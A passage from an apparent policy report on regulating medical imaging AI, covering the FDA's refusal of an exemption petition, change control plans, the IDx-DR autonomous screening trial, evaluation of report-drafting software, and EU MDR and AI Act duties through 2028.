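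The premise has some merit. A radiologist can dismiss a mark on a normal rib at a glance, and the petition would have required users who could read the scan without help. The college valued this protection enough to think that standalone accuracy tests might replace reader studies for exempted devices if the FDA insisted on such users. That goes too far, given the evidence on automation bias. In Gichoya's mammography example, wrong suggestions misled radiologists who were qualified to read the images.

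### Monitoring in place of review

The FDA objected to the post-market plan because each manufacturer would assess the risk of its own device and decide whether its monitoring plan was proportionate to that risk. The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate individual plans. RSNA added that the infrastructure for monitoring AI after sale is underdeveloped, so removing premarket review would leave almost no independent assessment of safety.

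Monitoring is also slow when the disease is rare. A clinic would need about 70 patients with confirmed cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that means roughly 14,000 scans, which would take the clinic above more than a year, and the faulty software would remain in use during that time.

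A national registry would shorten the wait by pooling results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to require manufacturers of exempted products to join one and sell only to sites that had agreed by contract to contribute data. The statistical case for pooling is sound, but the college has an interest in the proposal because it runs such a registry, Assess-AI, which it offered as an example.

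The National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, discussed the history of mammography software in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). Hospitals widely adopted the older detection products before there was robust evidence that patients benefited. Later research found more recalls and false positives without a clear reduction in deaths. A large 2015 analysis that the centre cites found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the overall cancer detection rate.

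This history supports premarket review less clearly than the centre suggests. ImageChecker, the first of those products, had gone through full premarket approval, yet only studies after sale revealed that the benefit did not appear in ordinary practice. This is a good argument for monitoring AI products, but it does not show that monitoring alone would be enough, because the disappointing results came years after hospitals had bought the software.

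The centre also questioned the value of the FDA's test of a product's history. Adverse-event reporting is largely voluntary and good post-market studies are scarce, so a product may have no record of problems only because nobody looked for them. If the FDA did allow exemptions, the centre wanted them limited to clearly low-risk tools, with testing at several sites and public summaries of performance.

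### Who supported the petition and who opposed it

The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, most of them opposed. AI companies were divided. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that Lunit and Quibim backed the petition, while RevealDx asked the FDA to reject it entirely because it thought that exempting some diagnostic products could endanger the public. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of nearly 3,000 organisations, also opposed it.

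Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process "for every minor software update or new lesion type" adds cost and delay with little gain in safety. Minor updates, however, do not require a new 510(k). A manufacturer needs one only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or that makes a major change to the intended use. Adding a new lesion type is a bigger change, and the FDA's argument about task-specific skill applies to it directly.

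Quibim's complaint was more persuasive. It said that manufacturers seek clearance for one finding at a time, although radiologists look for many diseases in the same scan. American clinicians therefore often get isolated tools instead of a single system. Harrison.ai wanted the freedom to test many findings in one study. That is a reason to reconsider how the FDA wants such studies designed, but it doesn't justify ending the agency's review of the results.

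The American College of Radiology reported its members' concerns about the petition and proposed ten changes in case the FDA decided to grant it, but did not ask the FDA to reject it. Several of these points concerned the burden on clinics. If the FDA stopped checking products, hospitals would have to do more of the checking, yet providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions might cope, but small practices would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

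Clinics would also have lost the public 510(k) summary for exempted products, although Lin and colleagues found that these summaries often omit basic facts. The college wanted a public "model card" in its place, along with summaries of the monitoring plan and its results. It also warned that an exemption could complicate billing, since the criteria for permanent US procedure codes refer to FDA clearance where the procedure requires it.

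RSNA opposed the exemption outright but agreed that the petitioner had identified real problems. It argued that rules that keep a model "locked" after clearance can create risk, because patients and scanners change while the model stays the same. It wanted the FDA to strengthen PCCPs and make them mandatory.

The FDA refused the petition on the grounds that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). It suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of the petition's aims through PCCPs and encouraged them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

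### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports a median of 170.5 days from receipt to decision for traditional 510(k) submissions in that quarter. That is a long delay for a model that its maker could retrain in a few weeks. Congress created an alternative in December 2022. If the FDA authorises a PCCP with a device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

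The FDA described what such a plan should contain in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance and deliver the update.
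- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

The plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. It does not include minor changes, because the manufacturer can already make them under its own quality system. A general promise to improve the model does not qualify, because the FDA has to evaluate each modification before authorising the plan. Suitable changes might include better accuracy on the same task or support for another make of scanner. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a lung-clot detector into a lung-cancer detector. Updates may be manual or automatic if the plan covers them.

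A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission before it can release the change. If it releases the change without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms for a product that may not lawfully enter commerce. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a violation. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which guards against a chain of small changes.

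The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has a PCCP and, after an update, what changed and how well the new version performs. This matters to a clinic because its own tests may apply only to the old version. RSNA wanted stronger protection, including detailed version histories and continued access to earlier versions. It also proposed that hospitals as well as manufacturers report performance problems to the FDA, and that users be able to request changes to a PCCP.

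A PCCP and the petition would both let a manufacturer release a significant change without first sending the FDA the test results. Under a PCCP, the agency has already reviewed the change, the test and the pass mark, whereas under the petition the manufacturer would choose all three, subject to the general wording of the special controls.

Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs do not solve its main problem, which is the evidence the FDA demands for products that detect many findings. It endorsed other commenters' suggestions that standalone tests replace reader studies as the main evidence, and that the FDA accept more data from abroad and count time saved as a benefit. The company is right that a plan for future updates does little for a product the FDA has not yet cleared.

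Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound experts capture usable images of the heart, was an early imaging device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in February 2020, before Congress wrote PCCPs into law. Plans now appear in neighbouring fields too. Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared the platform, on which pathologists examine digital images of tissue, with a PCCP in August 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance meant to harmonise the rules for software.

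### Retraining for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that flags clots in the lung arteries on CT scans. Several customers plan to buy a new scanner that is not on the software's list of compatible models. In the company's tests, the current version catches 91% of clots on the old scanners but only 80% on the new one. The company has a PCCP for this situation. The PCCP and the figures are invented for illustration.

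| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the one existing model with images from the new scanner and add that scanner to the label. The patients, the type of scan and the purpose of the alert stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | Test on 300 scans with clots and 300 without from the new scanner, and the same numbers from the old ones. The test scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and developers cannot see them. |
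| Pass marks for the new scanner | The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity must lie above 85%. |
| Pass marks for the old scanners | The 95% confidence intervals for the change in sensitivity and in specificity must lie above −5 percentage points. |
| Impact assessment | The main risk is that the model gets worse on the old scanners as it adapts to the new one. The company controls this by testing both and keeping the current version available. |

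The company retrains the model and runs the test on the new scanner, and the model passes on both sensitivity and specificity. It detects 279 of the 300 clots, a sensitivity of 93% (interval about 90% to 96%), and leaves 273 of the 300 clot-free scans unflagged, a specificity of 91% (interval about 88% to 94%).

On the old scanners, the current version catches 273 of 300 clots and the retrained version 261. Because both versions read the same scans, the company can look at the cases on which they differ. The retrained version gains 6 clots that the current one missed and loses 18 that it caught. If *g* is the number gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the number of scans with clots, the change in sensitivity is

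d = (g − l) / n = (6 − 18) / 300 = −4 percentage points,

and an approximate 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n.

The interval runs from about −7.2 to −0.8 points. Its lower end is below −5, so the retrained version fails and the company cannot release it under the plan, regardless of its other results.

A protocol with a single pass mark for overall sensitivity would have approved the retrained version, although patients at hospitals with the old scanners would have been worse off. Across all 600 scans with clots, the current version detects 513 (85.5%) and the retrained version 540 (90%). The FDA's review of the plan gives someone outside the company a chance to insist on separate pass marks.

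The block makes customers with the new scanner wait. If its protocol allows another attempt, the company can add more images from the old scanners and retrain. It should then use fresh test scans to keep the test independent. Or it could keep the current model for the old scanners and use the retrained one only for the new scanner. That might be the better product, but the plan describes a single model, so the company would probably need a new 510(k) to sell it.

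## Software that drafts reports or reads images alone

The FDA accepted a standalone test for stroke triage software because a radiologist still reads every scan. Autonomous software has no such backup, since its result determines what happens to the patient before any specialist sees the image. The FDA authorised an autonomous product for eye disease in 2018. A radiologist is still involved when software drafts reports, but the software produces free text, which is harder to score than an alert. By early December 2026, no report-drafting product was known to have FDA clearance.

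### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks for it in retinal photographs that ordinary staff take at a primary care clinic. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2018), the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should return in 12 months.

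Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the trial behind the De Novo authorisation of 11 April 2018. The maker, IDx, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. For part of the trial, IDx sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more disease. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

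After the software produced its result, a professional photographer took wider images with a different camera and also took a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre graded these without seeing the software's output, and their majority vote set the reference standard. Both the software and the experts reached a result for 819 patients.

| Measure | Patients | Result | 95% confidence interval |
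|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.9% to 93.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 173 of 238 | 72.7% | not given |
| Negative predictive value | 556 of 581 | 95.7% | not given |

IDx had set thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results exceeded them. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be below the threshold.

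The software missed 25 patients with disease. It caught everyone at level 43 or above on the grading scale, where level 35 already counted as more than mild. The FDA considered the misses tolerable partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later screening may catch it, reasoning that would not apply to a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.

### Images the software cannot grade

IDx-DR checks image quality as well as looking for disease. If the photographs are inadequate, it advises the operator on how to retake them. In the trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 23.6% needed drops to widen their pupils before the software could give a result. If the software still gives no result, the clinic should, according to the label, retest the patient immediately or refer them to a specialist. A cataract or advanced retinopathy may be spoiling the photographs.

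Thirty-eight patients with a reference grade received no result from the software (another passage in the summary gives 33). Ten of the 38 had more than mild retinopathy. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity falls to 83.2% (173 of 208). If the clinic refers all ten, 88.0% of patients with disease (183 of 208) reach a specialist. Withholding a result therefore protects patients only if the clinic follows up with them.

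Another 35 patients had no complete reference grade. IDx calculated a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, assuming all of them had the disease.

### Why past images were not enough

A test on stored photographs could have shown how well the software recognises retinopathy, but not whether a novice can take usable pictures after four hours of training or how many patients would leave without a result. Stored collections also tend to contain images that someone considered good enough to keep.

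The special controls that came with IDx-DR's authorisation require the maker to test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it and to measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. The maker must also provide a training programme and test whether it works. A retrospective test alone is very unlikely to satisfy these controls, although they do not explicitly require a prospective trial.

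IDx measured how much the software's results varied by having 24 of the patients photographed ten times each, by three operators using two cameras. Of the 235 gradable sets of images, only one gave a different result from the same patient's other sets.

Removing the specialist also removes the chance that someone will notice a different disease. According to its label, IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. A primary care doctor usually cannot check the result by looking at the photograph. In its comments on the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, the American College of Radiology asked the agency to address autonomous AI whose users are not qualified to act as a safeguard.

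### Autonomous reports in Europe

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification since 2022. It may issue a final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist, but only when it finds no abnormality and its confidence is high. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist, so it never diagnoses a disease alone. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for mammograms. In September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification, valid in 32 European countries, for autonomous reports on normal breast screening exams. EU law has separate requirements for human oversight.

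When software reads images alone, nobody checks the reports it files, so its operating point must favour sensitivity heavily. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal.

| Operating point | Normal X-rays filed by the software | Abnormal X-rays filed as normal | X-rays left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity, 30% specificity | 1,800 | 40 | 8,160 |
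| 99.9% sensitivity, 15% specificity | 900 | 4 | 9,096 |

The stricter setting cuts errors by nine-tenths but halves the work saved. At the looser setting, about one filed report in 46 is wrong. Radiologists never see the X-rays behind these reports, so the hospital would need to have them check a random sample to discover the errors.

### What a breakthrough designation means

Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts the report. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covered First Read's breakthrough designation in June. Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation in November for software that also uses the patient's earlier images, reports and clinical history. The radiologist is supposed to review the draft from either product.

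A breakthrough device designation speeds up the FDA's review. The programme is for technologies that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating diseases (University of Iowa, 2018). The manufacturer must still obtain authorisation before selling the device. IDx-DR was authorised about two months after its designation, but only 16% of designated devices have ever been authorised, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Some of the others were designated recently and may still be authorised.

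Harrison.ai states that its drafting software is for investigational use only. In a small reader study, the company found that drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test on 14 types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The company's announcement does not state how many errors the drafts contained or how many of them radiologists corrected. Without those figures, the time saved is hard to interpret, because a radiologist who checks less carefully also finishes sooner. A reader study could test how carefully radiologists check drafts by including some with known errors.

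In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content such as text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) appears to contradict this. It describes the December 2025 clearance of a product from UpDoc as covering a function based on a large language model. The product follows up with patients between visits and does not draft radiology reports. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as having a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol.

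### Why free text is hard to score

Sensitivity and specificity apply to questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a clot. A report contains many statements, and each can be wrong in several ways. Suppose the correct report describes a small collapsed area of the left lung. A draft that places the collapse in the right lung identifies the disease but could direct a doctor to the wrong side of the chest. Another draft may name the correct side but describe growth since an earlier X-ray that does not exist.

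Specificity is particularly hard to measure because it requires a count of correct negatives. A normal report omits thousands of diseases the patient does not have, and there is no natural way to count them. Free text also lacks a single score and threshold from which to calculate an AUROC, and its wording may change when the software reads the same image twice.

A tester can still choose a list of findings and check whether each draft mentions them, as Harrison.ai did with 14 findings. This measures sensitivity for each listed finding but ignores the rest of the draft. Comparing the draft's wording with a radiologist's report is a worse test, because "there is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

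FDA slides on the subject describe three ways to evaluate a model: benchmarks, expert review and review by another model. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, allow direct comparisons between products, but they cover limited tasks and developers can tune a model to them. Experts can judge whether an error matters to the patient, so a useful measure might be the share of drafts with at least one clinically serious error. Expert time is expensive, which makes using a second language model as the judge attractive.

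A model judge makes errors too. If it catches a share *s* of the faulty drafts and wrongly faults a share *f* of the sound ones, then

reported error rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the true rate is 3%, the judge's sensitivity (*s*) is 80% and its false-positive rate (*f*, or 1 minus its specificity) is 5%, the measured rate is 7.25%, more than twice the true figure. Testers can correct for this if human experts grade a sample of the same drafts to estimate *s* and *f*.

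The tester also has to decide how well the software must perform. According to Innolitics, the FDA has suggested comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The second standard is easier to meet, since roughly half of clinicians perform better than the median.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

These suggestions come from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stresses on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects.

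In the paper, the FDA would rate risk on two scales. One is how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting fully autonomously. The other is the harm a wrong output could cause. In the agency's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. By the same reasoning, a chest X-ray report sent out without a radiologist reading it would carry more risk than a draft that a radiologist edits. The type of model does not by itself determine how software should be assessed. DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector, which the FDA cleared in September, is built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News, but its output is a marked finding, which the usual measures can score.

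According to DHInsights, the FDA also doubts that tests designed for bounded inputs and fixed outputs suit generative AI. Its proposed alternative is modelled on the assessment of doctors, who sit exams, practise under supervision and face later checks rather than being tested on every possible patient. For a device, the exam would be a set of benchmarks covering ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
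|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the approved purpose despite manipulation, and signalling uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, measurements and calculations, and clear communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and reworded inputs, and performance in subgroups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | For software that carries out several steps itself: planning within limits, noticing tool errors and pausing for human approval |

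The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from past patient data, through a "shadow" trial in which the software runs on real cases but clinicians do not see its output, to a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device. A shadow trial would be a good way to test the text of draft reports, but it cannot show whether radiologists overlook errors in them.

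After sale, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real output and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. This trade-off is milder than the one in Harrison.ai's petition because the agency would still review each product first. Innolitics, which helps companies through that review, supports the idea because a premarket study captures only one version at one moment. That is true, but the delay in spotting errors remains a problem.

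Many products will also depend on another company's foundation model, which may change without the device maker's involvement. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. The device maker would still have to test the finished product.

### Legal objections and other responses

The FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do all this. Lenz (2026) concludes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the premarket proposals appear to fit existing processes but that the post-market controls may need new authority. Lenz also notes that the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should set pass marks for software with varied outputs, although every test depends on them.

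Another objection to comparing software with doctors is that, in the United States, the states license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The objection is weaker for a narrow product such as IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised as a device under its ordinary rules, than for software that would interpret any scan and decide what to do next.

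Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify which functions count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires or how the two scales relate to the existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk scales but asks for refinements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing health care providers argue that manufacturers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI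 medical devices*, 2026). It would still be unclear who is responsible for an error in a software-drafted report that a radiologist signed.

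## Two European laws on one device

In the European Union, imaging AI must meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. From 2 August 2028, most imaging AI must also meet the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, unless the EU changes the plan before then.

A hypothetical product searches chest CT scans for nodules, small round spots in the lung. Most nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers. The software marks and measures each suspected nodule, and a radiologist decides whether the patient needs another scan, a biopsy or nothing.

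### Risk class and the notified body

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, which covers software, the class of diagnostic software depends on the harm that a decision based on its output may cause. Slides from BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, reproduce much of the rule's wording.

| Class | What the decision may cause |
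|---|---|
| III | Death or an irreversible decline in health |
| IIb | A serious decline in health, or surgery |
| IIa | Less serious harm |

Most other software falls in class I, apart from software that monitors the body's functions.

The detector is most likely class IIb, although a literal reading might put it in class III because a missed lung cancer can be fatal. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, bases the class partly on how much the decision depends on the software. It normally places software that helps a radiologist diagnose a life-threatening disease in class IIb, and software that makes the diagnosis itself in class III.

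The maker of a class IIb device needs a certificate from a notified body before selling it. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file of at least one representative product from each group of similar devices. A company with several nodule detectors may therefore obtain its certificate after a close review of only one, although the notified body samples other files later. By contrast, the FDA reviews every 510(k) submission in the United States. After certification, the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The company must tell the notified body about any substantial changes planned to its quality system or range of devices.

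### Clinical evidence

The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. The maker of the nodule detector must show that nodules on CT are a meaningful sign of cancer, which published research already establishes. It must also show that the software finds and measures nodules correctly, and that the output is useful for the intended patients when the intended users work with it.

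The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity for the detector. It generally requires a clinical investigation, a formal study on patients, only for implants and class III devices. The detector's maker can instead rely on past scans, or on data from an equivalent product if it has sufficient access to those data. The notified body judges whether this evidence is enough.

Outsiders may never see the evidence, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A clinic that wants more than the instructions contain has to ask the manufacturer. Even the sparse 510(k) summaries that Lin and colleagues criticised give the public more information.

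### Security duties and surveillance after sale

The MDR's security requirements are brief and general. The maker must follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, and protect the device against unauthorised access. It must also tell clinics what hardware, network and security measures the software needs.

A separate MDR requirement for hardware faults says the maker must adopt suitable means to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks resulting from a single fault. In principle this covers a memory error that changes one of the model's numbers, but the MDR does not prescribe a test for such errors. It also does not mention poisoned training data or deliberately altered scans.

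After sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on the detector's performance under a written plan. For a class IIb device, the maker must update a safety report at least once a year and make it available to the notified body. It must continue to gather clinical data or justify not doing so.

The maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Indirect harm can qualify, as when a missed nodule delays treatment. The maker may not learn of an incident until long after the scan, which delays the deadline. It is debatable whether one missed nodule is a malfunction if the maker states in the instructions that the software misses one in ten. The maker must separately report a statistically significant rise in less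 serious incidents. This would be a better way to catch a gradual decline in the software's performance if clinics told the maker about their misses.

### What the AI Act adds

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device is high-risk if it is an AI system, or contains one as a safety component, and also needs assessment by a notified body. The nodule detector meets both conditions. The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the clinic the "deployer".

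| Article | Main duty | Closest duty in the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The maker manages risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life, including foreseeable misuse, and tests against thresholds set in advance | Similar for health and safety, but with no explicit duty on fundamental rights |
| 10: data | The maker documents where its data came from and how people labelled them, and looks for gaps and bias | No specific rules for training data |
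| 12: logging | The system automatically records events that help people trace risks and monitor its operation | No general duty to keep automatic logs |
| 14: human oversight | The maker designs the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it | General duties on usability and instructions |
| 26: deployers | The clinic follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversight and monitors the system | Little, because the MDR is aimed mainly at manufacturers |
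| 72: post-market monitoring | The maker collects performance data throughout the product's life and checks that the system still complies | Largely the same; the maker can use one system for both laws |

Article 10 could change how the detector is built, because it requires data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Lung cancer screening trials mostly recruit older people who smoke or used to smoke, so a model trained on their scans may do worse on young non-smokers. The maker would have to look for such a gap and address it. The Act does not specify how many scans from each group are enough.

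A hospital could use logs to detect a problem before biopsies show which patients have cancer. Suppose it takes 500 chest CTs a month and the software marks a nodule in 30% of them, or about 150. Chance alone would usually keep the monthly count between 130 and 170. If it falls to 110, the software, the scanner settings or the mix of patients has probably changed. But Article 12 does not list the events that an imaging product must record, so the maker could comply without making this check easy.

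Article 26 gives clinics legal duties for the software they use. The people who oversee the detector need the competence, training and authority to do so. Where the clinic controls the input, it must make sure the scans suit the detector's purpose. If the clinic has reason to think the detector presents a risk, it must stop using the detector and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

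For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the maker would report a patient's injury under the MDR alone.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must state the accuracy in the instructions but can choose the measure. That choice matters for a nodule detector because one scan may contain several nodules and several false marks. One company might report that its product finds 90% of nodules with an average of one false mark per scan, while a competitor might report 94% with four. The figures also depend on the smallest nodule the testers counted, so a clinic needs to know that size, the detection rate and the number of false marks for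 each product before it can compare them.

Robustness means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, such as a failing server or a scan with a wrong DICOM header. The maker may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the word "may" means that neither measure is compulsory. For the detector, a backup could be a second server. A fail-safe plan could make the software withhold its result and alert staff whenever an internal check fails, so that the radiologist knows to read the scan without it. A fail-safe plan offers no protection against faults that the system doesn't detect.

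If a system keeps learning after sale, the maker must also control feedback loops. For example, a radiologist may accept a false mark because the software suggested it, and the software may then learn from that decision as if it were correct. Planned changes to such a system do not require a new assessment if the maker described them in the original one. This rule resembles the US change control plan.

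The cybersecurity paragraph is more specific than anything in the MDR. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to five kinds of threat.

| Threat named in Article 15 | What it could mean for the detector |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone tampers with the training scans or their labels so that the model learns to ignore certain nodules |
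| Model poisoning | The maker builds on a ready-made model that someone has already tampered with |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Someone makes small changes to a patient's scan so that the model misses a nodule |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts information about the patients in the training data |
| Model flaws | Someone exploits a weakness in the model itself |

The list does not mention tampered chips. A chip with a hidden backdoor could still breach the general duty to resist interference, but a maker working through the named threats might never consider it. The Act also does not set a pass mark for any of the attacks or specify which stress tests a maker must run. That detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A maker that follows an officially listed standard is legally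 presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Many of those standards were still unfinished in 2026, so the EU postponed the duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The duties for regulated products were previously due to apply from 2 August 2027.

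White & Case note that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in another chapter and has in principle applied since August 2026. But it probably does not bind the maker of a nodule detector yet, because it concerns only high-risk systems, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also postpones the section that classifies systems as high-risk.

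A detector already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will generally be exempt from them until its maker changes the design significantly. Clinics may therefore use exempt products for years after 2028. Clinics must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus removed the stricter obligation to ensure a sufficient level.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so an AI feature that only adds convenience does not make a whole product high-risk. This does not help the maker of the nodule detector, because the software is itself the medical device. The maker could benefit more from the Commission's new power to limit the Act's requirements where sector law already contains equivalent ones. Until the Commission uses that power, the maker will have to prepare for both laws in full.

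### The proposal to move devices to the lighter track

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of the device rules that would also amend the AI Act, moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists the product laws the Act relates to. The full high-risk duties apply under Section A, which currently includes the MDR, while only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

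*Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the detector would remain high-risk in name, but the requirements in Chapter III would no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission would have to add AI requirements to the device rules through later legal acts that take Chapter III into account. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, by Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte, describes this as something the Commission could do, and notes that it had not proposed any such acts. If the Commission has the power to adopt them but no duty to do so, the gap might stay open indefinitely.

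In *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) read the proposal differently and expect that makers will still have to comply with Articles 8 to 15. The text of the Act better supports Kaufmann and colleagues' reading, because those articles are not among the few that apply directly to Section B products.

The Omnibus moved machines to the lighter track, but according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, it also obliges the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules. Those additions should apply by 2 August 2028.

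The reform would also rewrite Rule 11. TMF (2026), a German medical research association, says the aim is to place more software in lower risk classes while preserving patient safety. If a product dropped to class I, its maker would usually not need a notified body, and the product would then fall outside the AI Act's high-risk group even if devices stayed in Section A. A cancer detector is unlikely to qualify for class I, but simpler imaging tools might.

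The European Parliament had already tried to move devices to Section B during the Omnibus negotiations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) recounts how the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements and prevailed on 7 May 2026. The device reform reopened the question, and the Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that their talks could start at the end of the year. Until they adopt a reform, devices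 stay in Section A and the 2 August 2028 date still applies.

### Duplication or a gap in protection?

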